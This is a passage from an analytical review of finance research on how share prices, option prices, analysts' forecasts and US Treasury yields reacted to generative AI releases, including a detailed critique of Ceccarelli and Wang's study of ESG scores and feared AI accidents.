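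Some of the gain to shareholders may be a loss to employees. The effect on share prices was about 75% larger where the exposed tasks were core parts of people's jobs, and employers later advertised fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations. Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that investors expected firms to save on labour. In some industries, investors seem to have feared for the firms themselves. The first version of the study found that more exposed firms in real estate and leasing did worse than less exposed ones, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to displace them. Investors with this fear expect AI to work well, so researchers should not confuse it with a fear of accidents.

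In a talk published as the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), Gregor Schubert, one of the team, pointed to a second rise in the shares of the most exposed firms around GPT-4's release in March 2023. This is weaker evidence because investors already knew GPT-4 was coming, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days of the release.

### Taking ChatGPT away

Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT provided a test in the opposite direction. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until 28 April. If exposed firms had gained value because investors expected them to use the chatbot, they should have lost value when it became unavailable. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian firms with other European firms of similar size and profitability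 in the same industries. It found that highly exposed Italian firms lost about 9% relative to less exposed ones during the ban. Measuring exposure by how often a firm's managers mentioned AI in their latest earnings call gave a loss of 8.7%.

A 9% loss is far too large to be explained by a month without a chatbot alone. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only about 0.6%. The shares also did not recover in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors less confident in these firms' long-run prospects, perhaps because future privacy rules had become less certain. If so, the 9% loss combines the lost benefits of AI with a new fear of regulation.

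The ban also made Italian shares more expensive to trade. The gap between their buying and selling prices widened, especially for firms that few analysts followed. Investors pay less for shares that are costly to trade, so some of the fall may reflect higher trading costs rather than how the firms would use ChatGPT.

### Letting prices define exposure

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses share prices to determine which firms are exposed to AI. Its index of AI use combines weekly growth in text processed, money spent and number of users on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. A firm's AI beta measures how strongly its share price moved with this index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. Thirteen observations give only a rough estimate for any one firm,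 but the errors partly average out across portfolios of several hundred firms.

Borri and colleagues then looked at releases by five leading developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Firms with high AI betas outperformed firms with low ones by 1.7% over a five-day window. After they adjusted for five standard benchmarks and for momentum (the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well), the difference was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

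High-beta firms also did better by about 0.34% a week in weeks without a release, so not all of the 1.7% is a reaction to the releases. Borri and colleagues consider two explanations for this advantage. Investors may require a higher return for holding shares exposed to AI, or they may have kept revising their views of which firms AI would help. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a sample of about two years.

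An AI beta doesn't separate expected gains from feared losses either. Some firms have high betas because investors expect them to profit from AI, and others have negative betas because investors expect AI to ruin them. When a new model comes out, the gap between the two groups' returns widens whether the news is good for the first group or bad for the second.

### Put options

A researcher can isolate the fear of a large loss by looking at contracts that pay only if one occurs. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. If a share trades at $100, a put with a strike of $70 pays nothing at expiry unless the share has fallen below $70. If it has fallen to $60, the put pays $10. Traders call a put with a strike far below the current price a deep out-of-the-money put, or deep put.

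The table shows what investors might expect of the share in three months, before and after an AI release. For simplicity, it leaves out interest and assumes that investors don't mind risk.

| Share price in three months | Chance before the release | Chance after the release |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1% | 2% |
| $80 | 20% | 17% |
| $100 | 58% | 61% |
| $120 | 20% | 19% |
| $140 | 1% | 1% |

The average is $100 in both columns, so the share price does not move and an event study of it would find no effect. The standard deviation is $13.86 in both, so volatility does not change. But the chance of a crash to $60 doubles, so the price of a put with a strike of $70 doubles too, from 10 cents to 20 cents. The price of a put with a strike of $100 falls from $4.40 to $4.20, because a moderate fall in the share is now less likely.

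Researchers use two measures to detect such a change. One is option-implied skewness, which is calculated from options with many different strikes and describes how lopsided the distribution of future prices is. It is zero when the distribution is symmetrical and negative when the large risks are on the downside. In the example, it falls from zero to −0.18.

The second measure uses implied volatility, the volatility at which the standard Black-Scholes formula gives an option's actual price. If share prices behaved as the formula assumes, puts with different strikes would all have the same implied volatility. In practice, deep puts usually have a higher one because buyers pay extra for protection against a crash. The slope of implied volatility across puts measures how much extra they pay. In the example, the implied volatility of the $70 put rises from 34.4% to 38.5% while that of the $100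 put falls from 22.1% to 21.1%, so the gap widens from 12.3 to 17.4 percentage points.

In *The Price of Political Uncertainty*, Kelly, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) used this slope to study national elections and global summits. They compared stock-index options whose terms spanned the event with similar options whose terms did not, and found that investors paid more for protection against large falls before an event. This method requires traders to know the date in advance. ChatGPT's release was a surprise, so a researcher has to compare similar options before and after it, and Fed decisions and inflation figures can also affect that comparison.

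Deep puts on smaller firms also trade rarely, which makes their prices unreliable. If a dealer will buy the $70 put for 5 cents and sell it for 25, a rise in its value from 10 to 20 cents may not change either quote.

### What option prices leave out

Real investors mind risk, so the price of a put reflects both how likely they think it is to pay and how much they would value the payment. They multiply the probability of each outcome by M, the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. Economists rescale the results to add up to 100% and call them risk-neutral probabilities, because investors who didn't mind risk would pay the same prices if they believed these probabilities.

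Suppose option prices imply a 10% risk-neutral probability of a slump that cuts everyone's consumption by 30%. If γ is 2, people value an extra dollar about twice as much in the slump, so they must think its actual probability is about 5%. If γ is 4, they value the dollar about four times as much, so they must think the probability is about 2.6%. When deep puts become more expensive after an AI release, investors may therefore think a crash is more likely, or they may dread it more.

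This problem is less serious for accidents at a single firm. A diversified investor is about equally rich whether or not the accident happens, so M barely changes and the risk-neutral probability is close to the probability she actually assigns. For a disaster that hits the whole economy, the two probabilities can differ greatly. For extinction, M is zero, so the risk-neutral probability is also zero, whatever investors believe.

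Options also expire too soon to reveal much about distant dangers. Most trading in share options is in contracts that expire within a few months, and even the longest listed ones usually last no more than about three years. Suppose investors see a 0.1% chance each year of an AI failure that would cut the $100 share to $30. The chance over twenty years is about 2%, which a long-term shareholder should care about. But over three months it is only 0.025%, which raises the value of the $70 put by one cent, the smallest step in which US options trade.

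A disaster that investors don't expect before 2040 adds even less to the price of a three-month put. It matters only if investors could suddenly become more afraid of it and the share could fall sharply as a result before the put expires.

### What analysts' forecasts can add

Analysts' forecasts of firms' earnings, unlike share prices, don't depend on the return investors require, so they can help separate the cash-flow channel from the discount-rate channel. Eisfeldt and colleagues compared the median forecasts for each firm in the months before ChatGPT's release with those from December 2022 to May 2023. Forecasts of 2023 earnings rose by an extra 11 cents a share, or 2.6%, for firms with exposure one standard deviation higher. Revenue forecasts did not change significantly, which suggests that analysts expected lower costs rather than higher sales.

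Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that the new forecasts would justify a 6.7% increase in value, while the share-price reaction was only 1.7%. The five-point gap does not measure the losses investors feared, because the two figures are not comparable. The forecasts cover six months, including the release of GPT-4, while the share prices cover two weeks. Much of the 6.7% also comes from higher forecasts of long-term growth, a change that is significant only at the 10% level.

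Forecasts are a poor guide to rare losses because analysts usually predict a typical year rather than an average over all possible outcomes. Suppose 20 analysts expect a firm to earn $5 a share, and all come to believe that the chance of an AI failure costing $10 a share has risen from 1% to 3%. Expected earnings fall by 20 cents, or 4%. But the failure is still improbable, so all 20 may leave their forecasts at $5. Even if eight cut their forecasts by the full 20 cents, the median will still be $5.

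Analysts also commonly exclude one-off items such as legal settlements from their earnings forecasts, so the cost of a failure might not appear even in the forecast for the year it happens. Expected losses may therefore rise after an AI release without changing the forecasts. This limits what anyone can conclude from comparing forecasts for firms with high and low ESG scores, as Ceccarelli and Wang do.

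An AI product can also affect how analysts work. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the Italian ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. A new tool may therefore lead analysts to update their forecasts more often, and a researcher could mistake the more frequent updates for a change of opinion.

Analysts' forecasts are most informative alongside option prices. If a firm's share price barely moves after a release while its forecasts rise and its deep out-of-the-money puts become more expensive, feared losses have probably offset some of the expected gains. If the forecasts rise but the price of those puts doesn't change, investors may be less impressed by the new product than analysts are.

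## The ChatGPT release and firms' exposure to AI-related harms

Ceccarelli and Wang use share prices, option prices and analysts' forecasts to test whether ChatGPT's release made investors fear AI accidents at individual firms. They conclude that it did, and that investors have since demanded a higher return for holding shares in badly managed firms with high AI exposure. The evidence for the second conclusion is much weaker.

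The study concerns harms to single firms, so it has no bearing on fears of human extinction.

### Measuring management and AI exposure

Ceccarelli and Wang start with all listed US firms and drop those in information and in professional and technical services, which leaves about 1,830. Technology firms tend to have high ESG scores and often develop AI themselves, so including them would make it hard to separate investors' fear of accidents from their hopes for AI sales. This removes software firms but not chipmakers, which the industry classification counts as manufacturers.

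Outsiders can't observe how well a firm manages the dangers of AI, so Ceccarelli and Wang use the ESG score that the rating agency MSCI had given each firm by the end of October 2022. The average score is 4.9 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.95. MSCI assesses data privacy, product safety and the treatment of staff, considering both a firm's exposure to a problem and how well the firm controls it. Ceccarelli and Wang prefer these ratings to a measure based on firms' own reports because raters try to capture what firms actually do. They begin with the overall score rather than its social component to avoid picking whichever part gives the best result.

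The study measures a firm's AI exposure in three ways: the growth between 2010 and 2021 in the share of its employees with AI skills, the share of its work that generative AI could speed up, and its stock of useful data. The last two measures come from Eisfeldt and colleagues. A firm counts as highly exposed if it is above the median on all three. About 200 of the 1,168 firms with complete data qualify.

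The label is less demanding than it sounds. The median firm's share of AI workers hardly grew, and at three-quarters of firms it grew by no more than 0.05 percentage points, or five workers per 10,000. A firm could therefore pass the first test by hiring a few specialists.

### The reaction of share prices

Over the [-1,+10] window, the fifth of firms with the lowest ESG scores had an average CAR of −2.9%, compared with +1.0% for the fifth with the highest. This gap of about four points is the raw difference between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents it as the difference after controlling for AI exposure. When Ceccarelli and Wang compare firms in the same industry and adjust for size, debt, profitability and similar characteristics, the gap is 3.0 points. Among the firms with AI data, it is 2.3 points.

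Across all firms, an ESG score one standard deviation higher was associated with a CAR 1.11 points higher, or 1.17 points per ESG point. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 3.6, and values beyond about 2 are significant at the 5% level. The estimate in earlier sections was lower, at 0.80 points per ESG point, mostly because it covers only firms with AI data. Limiting the sample to those firms removes a third of it and lowers the estimate from 1.17 to 0.90. Controlling for AI exposure then lowers it to 0.80.

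Investors also expected AI to be profitable. Firms with high AI exposure had CARs 1.9 points higher than other firms. Kris Shen's *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025) ranked firms by how much managers and analysts discussed AI on conference calls, and found that the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by a similar amount, 1.5 points.

But firms with the lowest ESG scores did not share in this gain. The table shows CARs in percentage points, adjusted for industry and other characteristics, relative to firms with lower AI exposure that were not in the lowest fifth of ESG scores.

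| | Lower AI exposure | High AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ESG fifth | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| All other firms | 0 | +2.5 |

A poor ESG score made almost no difference among firms with lower AI exposure. Among highly exposed firms, the gap between those with poor scores and the rest was 5.2 points, which is 4.79 points wider than among less exposed firms (t = −3.5). This pattern matches the prediction of the model of sudden losses and is the study's best evidence that the reaction was related to AI.

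However, the estimate depends on few firms. If ESG scores are spread evenly among the 200 firms with high AI exposure, only about 40 are in the lowest fifth. If two of those 40 had each lost 20% for unrelated reasons, the group's average return would have fallen by one percentage point.

Ceccarelli and Wang also leave the interaction out of their strictest test, which is Cohn and colleagues' comparison with ordinary dates. They use it to obtain a p-value of about 0.01 for the ESG score, although, as noted earlier, a year of prices can't support that much precision. They report no such p-value for the 4.79-point difference. That p-value would be easy to calculate and matters more, because many kinds of news could make low-scoring firms do badly for two weeks.

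The comparison also gives an estimate of 1.40 points per ESG point, while the main regression gives 0.80. Ceccarelli and Wang describe the larger estimate as in line with their other results. Part of the difference may arise because the comparison subtracts the average slope on earlier dates. That average would have to be about −0.6 to explain the whole difference, which would mean that low-scoring firms had usually done better than high-scoring ones before the release.

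### Which parts of the score mattered

MSCI divides its score into Environmental, Social and Governance pillars. If investors feared privacy violations and unsafe products, the Social pillar should matter most. Ceccarelli and Wang find that a Social score one standard deviation higher was associated with a CAR 0.53 points higher (t = 2.2), and that this association came entirely from firms with high AI exposure. Neither of the other pillars has a statistically significant effect.

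The contrast between the pillars is weaker than those tests suggest. Among firms with high AI exposure, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in the Social score raised CAR by about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.4 for the Environmental score. The Environmental estimate is less precise, and the score also seems to have helped firms with lower exposure, by about 0.7 points. But the two estimates are too close to rule out an equally large environmental effect. Good management of carbon emissions should not protect a firm from a chatbot's mistakes, so an effect of that size would suggest that the returns reflect other news or some broader characteristic of high-scoring firms.

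Ceccarelli and Wang then test 15 narrower components of the score. The privacy and data security component has by far the strongest relationship with returns. A score one standard deviation lower went with a CAR 2.2 points lower (t = 4.6), though MSCI gives this score to only 576 of the firms. This result supports their interpretation, because a fear of AI-related data breaches would affect this component most directly.

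Even so, the t-statistic of 4.6 probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Ceccarelli and Wang cluster their standard errors by industry, and Cohn and colleagues had to multiply such standard errors by 2.2 on average to get the correct false-positive rate. The same correction would reduce the t-statistic to 2.1, which is unremarkable for the strongest of 15 results.

MSCI also reports how exposed a firm is to privacy problems and how well it manages them. More exposed firms did worse (t = −2.8), and firms that managed these problems well did better (t = 2.3). The model allows for both, but exposure partly reflects what business a firm is in, so firms that hold a lot of customer records may have suffered from news about consumer spending or interest rates.

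Firms that scored well on developing their staff also had higher returns (t = 2.2). Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that such firms can attract AI talent. If so, the higher returns reflect an expected gain from AI rather than protection against its dangers, and ESG scores capture some of the optimism they are supposed to leave out.

### Options and forecasts

If investors came to fear sudden losses at firms with low ESG scores, the prices of options on those firms should have reflected it. Ceccarelli and Wang compare November with December 2022 and find that skewness fell more at firms with lower ESG scores (t = 2.34). The slope of implied volatility across put options also rose more at these firms (t = −1.83), meaning that protection against a crash became relatively more expensive. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the second is significant only at the 10% level.

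Both effects are small. Skewness fell by about 0.006 more for a firm whose ESG score was one standard deviation lower. Ceccarelli and Wang point out that this is 8% of the average skewness before the release. But it is only about 4% of the standard deviation of changes in skewness across firms, which was 0.13. The effect on the slope is also about 4% of the standard deviation of changes in the slope.

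The skewness figure is also ambiguous. Ceccarelli and Wang first describe calculating it from option prices, which would reflect investors' expectations. Elsewhere they call it "realized skewness" and explain that they estimate it from a short window of daily returns. Realised skewness describes how lopsided recent returns were, so a few bad days in December would lower it even if investors had no new fears about the future.

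The largest problem is that the option results show no relationship with AI exposure. If investors feared AI accidents, options on the firms most exposed to AI should have reacted the most. The interaction between the Social score and high AI exposure has a t-statistic of 0.8 for skewness and 0.3 for the slope, and the slope estimate has the wrong sign.

Ceccarelli and Wang reply that fewer firms have usable option data and that option measures are noisy, so a real difference could go undetected. This is reasonable, since the skewness test covers only 956 firms, of which perhaps 160 have high exposure. They also argue that options show how investors price bad outcomes in general, while the effect on a firm's value depends on how much AI it uses. This is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which using AI raises a firm's own chance of an accident, because an option on a firm's shares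 pays out according to what happens to that firm.

In the three months after the release, changes in analysts' forecasts were not related to firms' ESG scores, whether the forecasts were for one year ahead, five years ahead or the long term. For one-year earnings, the t-statistic is −0.2. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors raised the return they require rather than revising their expectations of firms' earnings.

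The one-year result is fairly precise, and is inconsistent with an upward revision of more than about 0.06 standard deviations of analysts' forecasts per ESG point. If the standard deviation of forecasts for a typical firm is 5% of its earnings, that is a revision of 0.3% of earnings. The main weakness of this test is that analysts' forecasts usually leave out rare losses, not that it has low power.

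Neither the February 2026 paper nor the abstract on Ceccarelli's website separates a higher expected loss from a higher required return. The option evidence can't separate them, because a higher expected loss alone would also make puts more expensive. The abstract draws the same conclusion as the paper from a rise in implied volatility, which the paper describes as difficult to attribute to a specific channel.

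### Slow learning or other news

The relationship between ESG scores and returns took about two weeks to build up. It was not statistically significant for CAR[-1,+1] (t = 1.2) and became significant at the 5% level only when the window extended to five days after the release.

Slow learning could explain the delay, but it would be odd for investors to recognise the gains sooner than the dangers. Ceccarelli and Wang don't report how quickly the effect of AI exposure itself appeared. If firms with high exposure gained at once and low-scoring firms fell behind a week later, investors would have had to learn about the gains and the dangers separately.

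Other news could also produce a gap that grows with the window. Cohn and colleagues find that when firms with a given characteristic earn higher returns than other firms on one ordinary day, they are slightly more likely than usual to do so on the following days. A difference between firms can therefore build up over two weeks without any single event causing it. The first half of December 2022 was also full of news about inflation and interest rates.

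Ceccarelli and Wang reply that the gap did not close in the month after the release. This is good evidence against a temporary dip caused by investors who had to sell quickly. It is not evidence against the other explanations, such as a change in the outlook for interest rates, which can also have a lasting effect on share prices.

Adjusting for the returns of small firms, firms with low valuations and firms whose shares had recently done well is a more relevant defence. The result is still significant at the 5% level after this adjustment (t = 2.5), but not after subtracting only the market's return (t = 1.8).

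### What an ESG score stands for

A firm with a poor ESG score may differ from others in many ways unrelated to how it handles AI. If it is badly run or slow to adopt new technology, for example, investors could have sold its shares because they expected it to gain less from ChatGPT.

Ceccarelli and Wang address the second possibility well. Within industries, they find no significant relationship between ESG scores and any of their three measures of AI exposure. Low-scoring firms had apparently hired as many AI specialists as their competitors and had as much work that AI could speed up. They may still have been worse at turning these advantages into profit, since none of the measures captures that ability.

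To show that the ESG scores contain information about accidents, Ceccarelli and Wang test whether the scores predict cyber attacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024. For each extra ESG point in October 2022, a firm was 0.9 percentage points less likely to have an incident over the two years (t = −1.9), or 1.4 percentage points less likely after controlling for its stock of data (t = −2.2). The raters can't have been reacting to these incidents, because the scores came first.

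This supports the choice of measure, but the incidents include all kinds of cyber attack, whether or not they involved AI. A well-run firm would presumably have fewer of them anyway, so the test can't distinguish good management of AI from good management in general. A stricter test would check whether the scores predict incidents better at firms with high AI exposure.

They also argue that if ESG scores simply measured quality, investors should have rewarded the best firms as well as punishing the worst. In the full sample, only the lowest fifth differs clearly from the middle, by 2.3 points. Among the firms with AI data, however, the lowest fifth trails the middle by 1.7 points, the second-lowest by 1.3 and the second-highest by 0.8, although the last difference is not statistically significant. Investors therefore do not seem to have singled out the very worst managers in this sample,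 which matters most for a claim about AI.

The result also depends on the rating agency. The relationship is a little weaker with S&P Global's scores than with MSCI's, but still significant (t = 2.5). With Sustainalytics' scores, it is about half as strong as with MSCI's and could easily be due to chance (t = −1.1; the sign is negative because a higher Sustainalytics score means more risk).

Ceccarelli and Wang attribute such differences to errors in the ratings, which weaken the measured relationship with returns. To correct for this, they use one agency's scores to predict another's and keep only the part on which the two agree. The estimates become four times as large for S&P Global and eight times as large for Sustainalytics, and both are significant. Taken literally, this means that about three-quarters of the variation in S&P Global's scores, and seven-eighths of that in Sustainalytics',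 is noise. The correction is valid only if the agencies' scores agree solely because they measure risk management well. If the agencies all give high marks to large, cautious firms, for example, the correction also magnifies the effect of being large and cautious.

### The returns of 2023 and 2024

If investors began to require a higher return for holding low-scoring shares, those shares should have earned more than others after the initial fall. Ceccarelli and Wang test this among firms with high AI exposure, using a portfolio that buys shares in the lowest fifth of ESG scores and bets against those in the highest fifth. They weight the shares equally at the start of January 2023 and leave the portfolio unchanged until the end of December 2024.

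The portfolio gained about 55% over the two years. Adjusted for standard benchmarks, it earned between 0.081% and 0.087% a day, with t-statistics between 2.1 and 2.3. A second portfolio, built the same way from firms with lower AI exposure, gained 16%, mostly after the November 2024 presidential election. Its adjusted return was close to zero. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a continuing premium for the danger of AI accidents.

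They add that the first portfolio draws on only 211 firms, that its return ignores trading costs, and that t-statistics below 3 are too low to establish a new source of risk that investors price. Each side of the portfolio holds about 42 stocks. If one stock on the buying side rose tenfold while the others stayed flat, that side would gain 21%. Ceccarelli and Wang say the results are broadly similar when larger firms get more weight. They don't directly test the difference between the two portfolios' returns. If those returns were independent, the difference would have a t-statistic of about 1.8.

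The size of the return is a more serious problem. The following calculation is not in the paper. A return of 0.08% a day is about 20% a year. In December 2022, low-scoring firms with high AI exposure lost about 5% relative to similar firms with better scores. If a higher required return caused that fall, we can calculate how much higher it was.

Leibowitz, Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Total Differential Approach to Equity Duration*, put the traditional measure of a share's sensitivity to its required return at 20 years or more, which means that the price falls by at least 20% when the required return rises by one percentage point. They warn that the measure is too high when inflation causes the rise, because inflation also has an offsetting effect on the price. A new fear of accidents is not offset in this way. If a one-point rise lowers the price by 25%, a 5% fall implies that investors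 began to require an extra 0.2 points a year, one-hundredth of what the portfolio earned.

The conclusion does not depend on exactly how sensitive the share price is to the required return. If a one-point rise in the required return lowered the price by only 10%, a 5% fall would imply an extra required return of half a point a year. Even if investors required the premium for only two years, a 5% fall would provide only about 2.5 extra points a year. An extra 20 points in each of those years would have required an initial fall of about 30%.

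Chance could explain part of the return. The estimate of the daily return is so imprecise that the true return could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 39% a year. A true return near the bottom of that range could be a short-lived premium, but then most of what the portfolio earned was luck. Investors might also have required most of the premium before ChatGPT came out, which would undermine the idea that they had neglected the danger until the release.

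At the portfolio's average rate of gain, low-scoring firms would have recovered their whole 5% loss in about three months. The returns of 2023 and 2024 were therefore far too large to be mainly the premium implied by the fall in December. More likely, these firms had better news than investors expected, or fears about them faded.

Realised returns can be a misleading guide to the returns investors require. In *Dissecting Green Returns*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021) examined a period in which the shares of environmentally friendly US firms did better than those of polluters. They attribute this to an unexpectedly strong rise in concern about the climate, and estimate that investors had expected lower returns from the green shares. Borri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own finding that firms with high AI betas earned more from 2024 to 2026.

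Ceccarelli and Wang's test assumes that no major news about AI dangers arrived while they held the portfolio. But that period includes the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, which they treat elsewhere as that kind of news.

A better test would estimate the returns investors expected rather than the returns they earned. Pástor and colleagues do this by finding the discount rate that reconciles a firm's share price with its forecast earnings. Kris Shen uses option prices to estimate expected returns for large US firms, and finds that they were 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month higher for the firms most exposed to AI than for the least exposed. The gap in realised returns was 0.96 points. Either method would show whether investors expected higher returns from low-scoring firms with high AI exposure after November 2022 than before.

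*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) also casts doubt on a premium for privacy failures. Yanhui Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the type of AI risk they covered and measured how each firm's shares responded to unexpected increases in each type of coverage. If investors require a premium for privacy and security risks, shares that fall on such news should earn more on average. She finds no reliable difference in any of 75 versions of the test. Only news classified as misinformation carries a consistent premium, and the largest peaks in that coverage were mostly about AI regulation. She argues that investors can diversify away harms specific to one firm, which is also the standard theoretical objection to Ceccarelli and Wang's model.

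Her privacy result is weak evidence on its own because the portfolios she compared hardly differed in the exposure she wanted to test. Firms that had responded differently to privacy news over the previous three months responded almost identically the following month.

Even without a premium, the fall in December 2022 could reflect a higher expected loss. An extra 1% chance each year of losing a fifth of the firm's value costs shareholders 0.2% of that value a year, enough to lower the price by about 5% under the same assumption about sensitivity. The later cyber incidents suggest that this frequency is reasonable. Ceccarelli and Wang estimate that a typical firm in the lowest ESG fifth was 0.7 to 1 percentage point more likely to have an incident each year than a typical firm outside it. But most breaches cost far less than a fifth of a firm's value, so if fear of AI accidents caused the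 whole fall, investors either expected much worse than the usual data breach or overreacted.

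## Government bond yields around many AI releases

Share prices can show which firms investors expect AI to help or harm. Researchers have used US government bonds to study whether investors expect AI to change living standards as a whole. Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields changed around the time of 30 major releases from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose these four companies because they most often had models near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people rate models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

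Andrews and Farboodi found that government bond yields fell around AI releases. In standard theory, yields should rise after a release that makes investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

### How large and how certain the fall is

Yields fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks after a release. They fell on both ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

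The table gives p-values corrected for testing twelve yield series at once. A 15-day window means 15 trading days on each side of the release.

| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
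| 13 that pushed AI forecasts back | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level. Andrews and Farboodi prefer the 30-day window in principle, but it gives weaker results because it includes more unrelated news. They had already used the 15-day window in 2025, so they did not choose that window to suit the new data. The time-shift test covers only 22 of the 30 releases.

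In the September 2025 version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. They stopped at the end of 2024 partly because tariffs and other changes in US policy began to move markets in 2025. More than half of the dates in the 2026 version come from 2025, so the larger sample includes the disturbance they had avoided. The change in beliefs they infer from each release is also about half as large as in the earlier version. Estimates often shrink when the first sample happened to be favourable, but Andrews and Farboodi also changed their window and methods.

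### Encouraging and disappointing releases

The last two rows of the table divide the releases by the change in Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. Yields fell around the 17 encouraging releases, which brought the median forecast forward. The change in yields around the 13 disappointing releases was no larger than chance would often produce.

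This pattern is the best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in yields. A bank failure or a low inflation figure can lower yields, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect general AI sooner.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by the change in forecasts and by the change in yields. Over the 15-day window, the two rankings were strongly correlated, at 0.50 for ten-year ordinary bonds and 0.61 for inflation-protected ones, and the corrected p-value for all maturities was 0.003. Over the 30-day window, the correlations dropped to 0.15 and 0.22, and the test found no detectable link (p = 0.44).

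It is also odd that yields did not rise around the disappointing releases, since news of slower progress should raise yields if news of faster progress lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these 13 releases were not really bad news. They looked at a second Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Around the disappointing releases, the forecast probability rose three times, fell once and otherwise stayed the same. It rose by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the encouraging releases.

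This explanation rests on very few events. Forecasters already put the probability above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all the movement comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. Only two of the 13 disappointing releases came out in those years.

### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use inflation-protected bonds and forward rates to convert the fall into a change in beliefs. If the ten-year real yield is 2% and the twenty-year real yield is 2.3%, the two yields imply a rate of about 2.6% a year for the second decade. Using only rates that start ten years from now excludes most news about the next few years, such as a change in central bank policy.

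They measure how much these forward rates changed from 30 days before a release to 30 days after it, and subtract the average change over all such periods in the sample. They do this for forward periods of one to ten years and fit a straight line through the results. In their model, the slope of the line reflects changes in uncertainty about growth, and its starting height reflects the other two beliefs:

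starting height = γ × change in expected growth + change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome

An extreme outcome here means extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. The slope was close to zero and not unusual compared with placebo dates. The starting height was −0.098 percentage points, lower than in all but 1.3% of placebo draws.

If only expected growth changed and γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points a year. With γ = 4, the drop would be 0.025 points. If only the chance of an extreme outcome changed, that chance fell by 0.098 points a year. Any combination of the two changes that satisfies the equation fits equally well.

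In the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi wrote that recent releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects on growth. They now present the model as one of several possible interpretations, and say they cannot tell from their data which is right.

### Adding up 30 releases

Thirty falls of 0.049 percentage points add up to 1.47 points, so an investor who expected consumption to grow by 2% a year in November 2022 would have expected only about 0.5% by the end of 2025. Alternatively, the annual chance that investors assigned to extinction or total abundance would have fallen by 2.93 points. Because a probability can't go below zero, they would have had to start at 2.93% a year or more, at a time when few of them had used a chatbot. An annual chance of 2.93% amounts to a 59% chance over any thirty-year period.

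These totals are too high even if the model is right. The conversion uses a simple average over releases, not the regression that divides each day's change among overlapping windows. Since the average trading day falls in more than two 30-day windows, multiplying by 30 counts many changes more than once. A rough correction would cut the totals to about 0.6 percentage points of growth or 1.3 percentage points of annual probability. Even the second corrected figure implies that investors initially saw about a one-in-three chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years.

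Actual yields did not collapse over this period, so other news must have pushed them up. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the large bond investment firm PIMCO, adds up the daily changes in a real forward rate on 43 days with significant AI releases since January 2023. The rate fell by about 100 basis points in total on those days and rose by about 200 on all the others. If a forward rate typically moves six basis points a day, the total for 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 39 basis points, so a fall of 100 is unlikely to be luck. The result depends on which releases PIMCO counted as significant.

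### Testing for extinction and abundance

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date stayed the same, as it would have if only the chance of extinction or abundance had changed. For example, if the yield on a twenty-year ordinary bond falls by 12 basis points and the yield on its inflation-protected counterpart falls by 8, the first bond's price rises by about 2.3% and the second's by 1.6%. The ratio then rises by 0.7%, which a change in beliefs about extinction or abundance alone could not cause.

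They find that the price of ordinary bonds did rise relative to inflation-protected ones. The change is marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more, and more significant at longer maturities. They conclude that something else must also have changed, and that investors probably came to expect lower inflation over the long run.

This rules out changed beliefs about extinction or abundance as the sole cause of the whole pattern, but they could still be the sole cause of the fall in real yields. Investors could have lowered their inflation forecasts, which moved the ratio, and separately lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction, which moved both yields. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to either belief. For example, investors in a panic tend to prefer ordinary Treasury bonds because they are easier to sell quickly than inflation-protected ones.

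### Why yields should not keep falling

Investors who use all available information should not change their minds in a predictable direction. Suppose a bond trader notices that the twenty-year yield falls by ten basis points around every major release, which raises the price of a twenty-year bond by about 2%. She should buy before the next release. If enough traders do the same, the price will rise before the release until they can expect no further gain.

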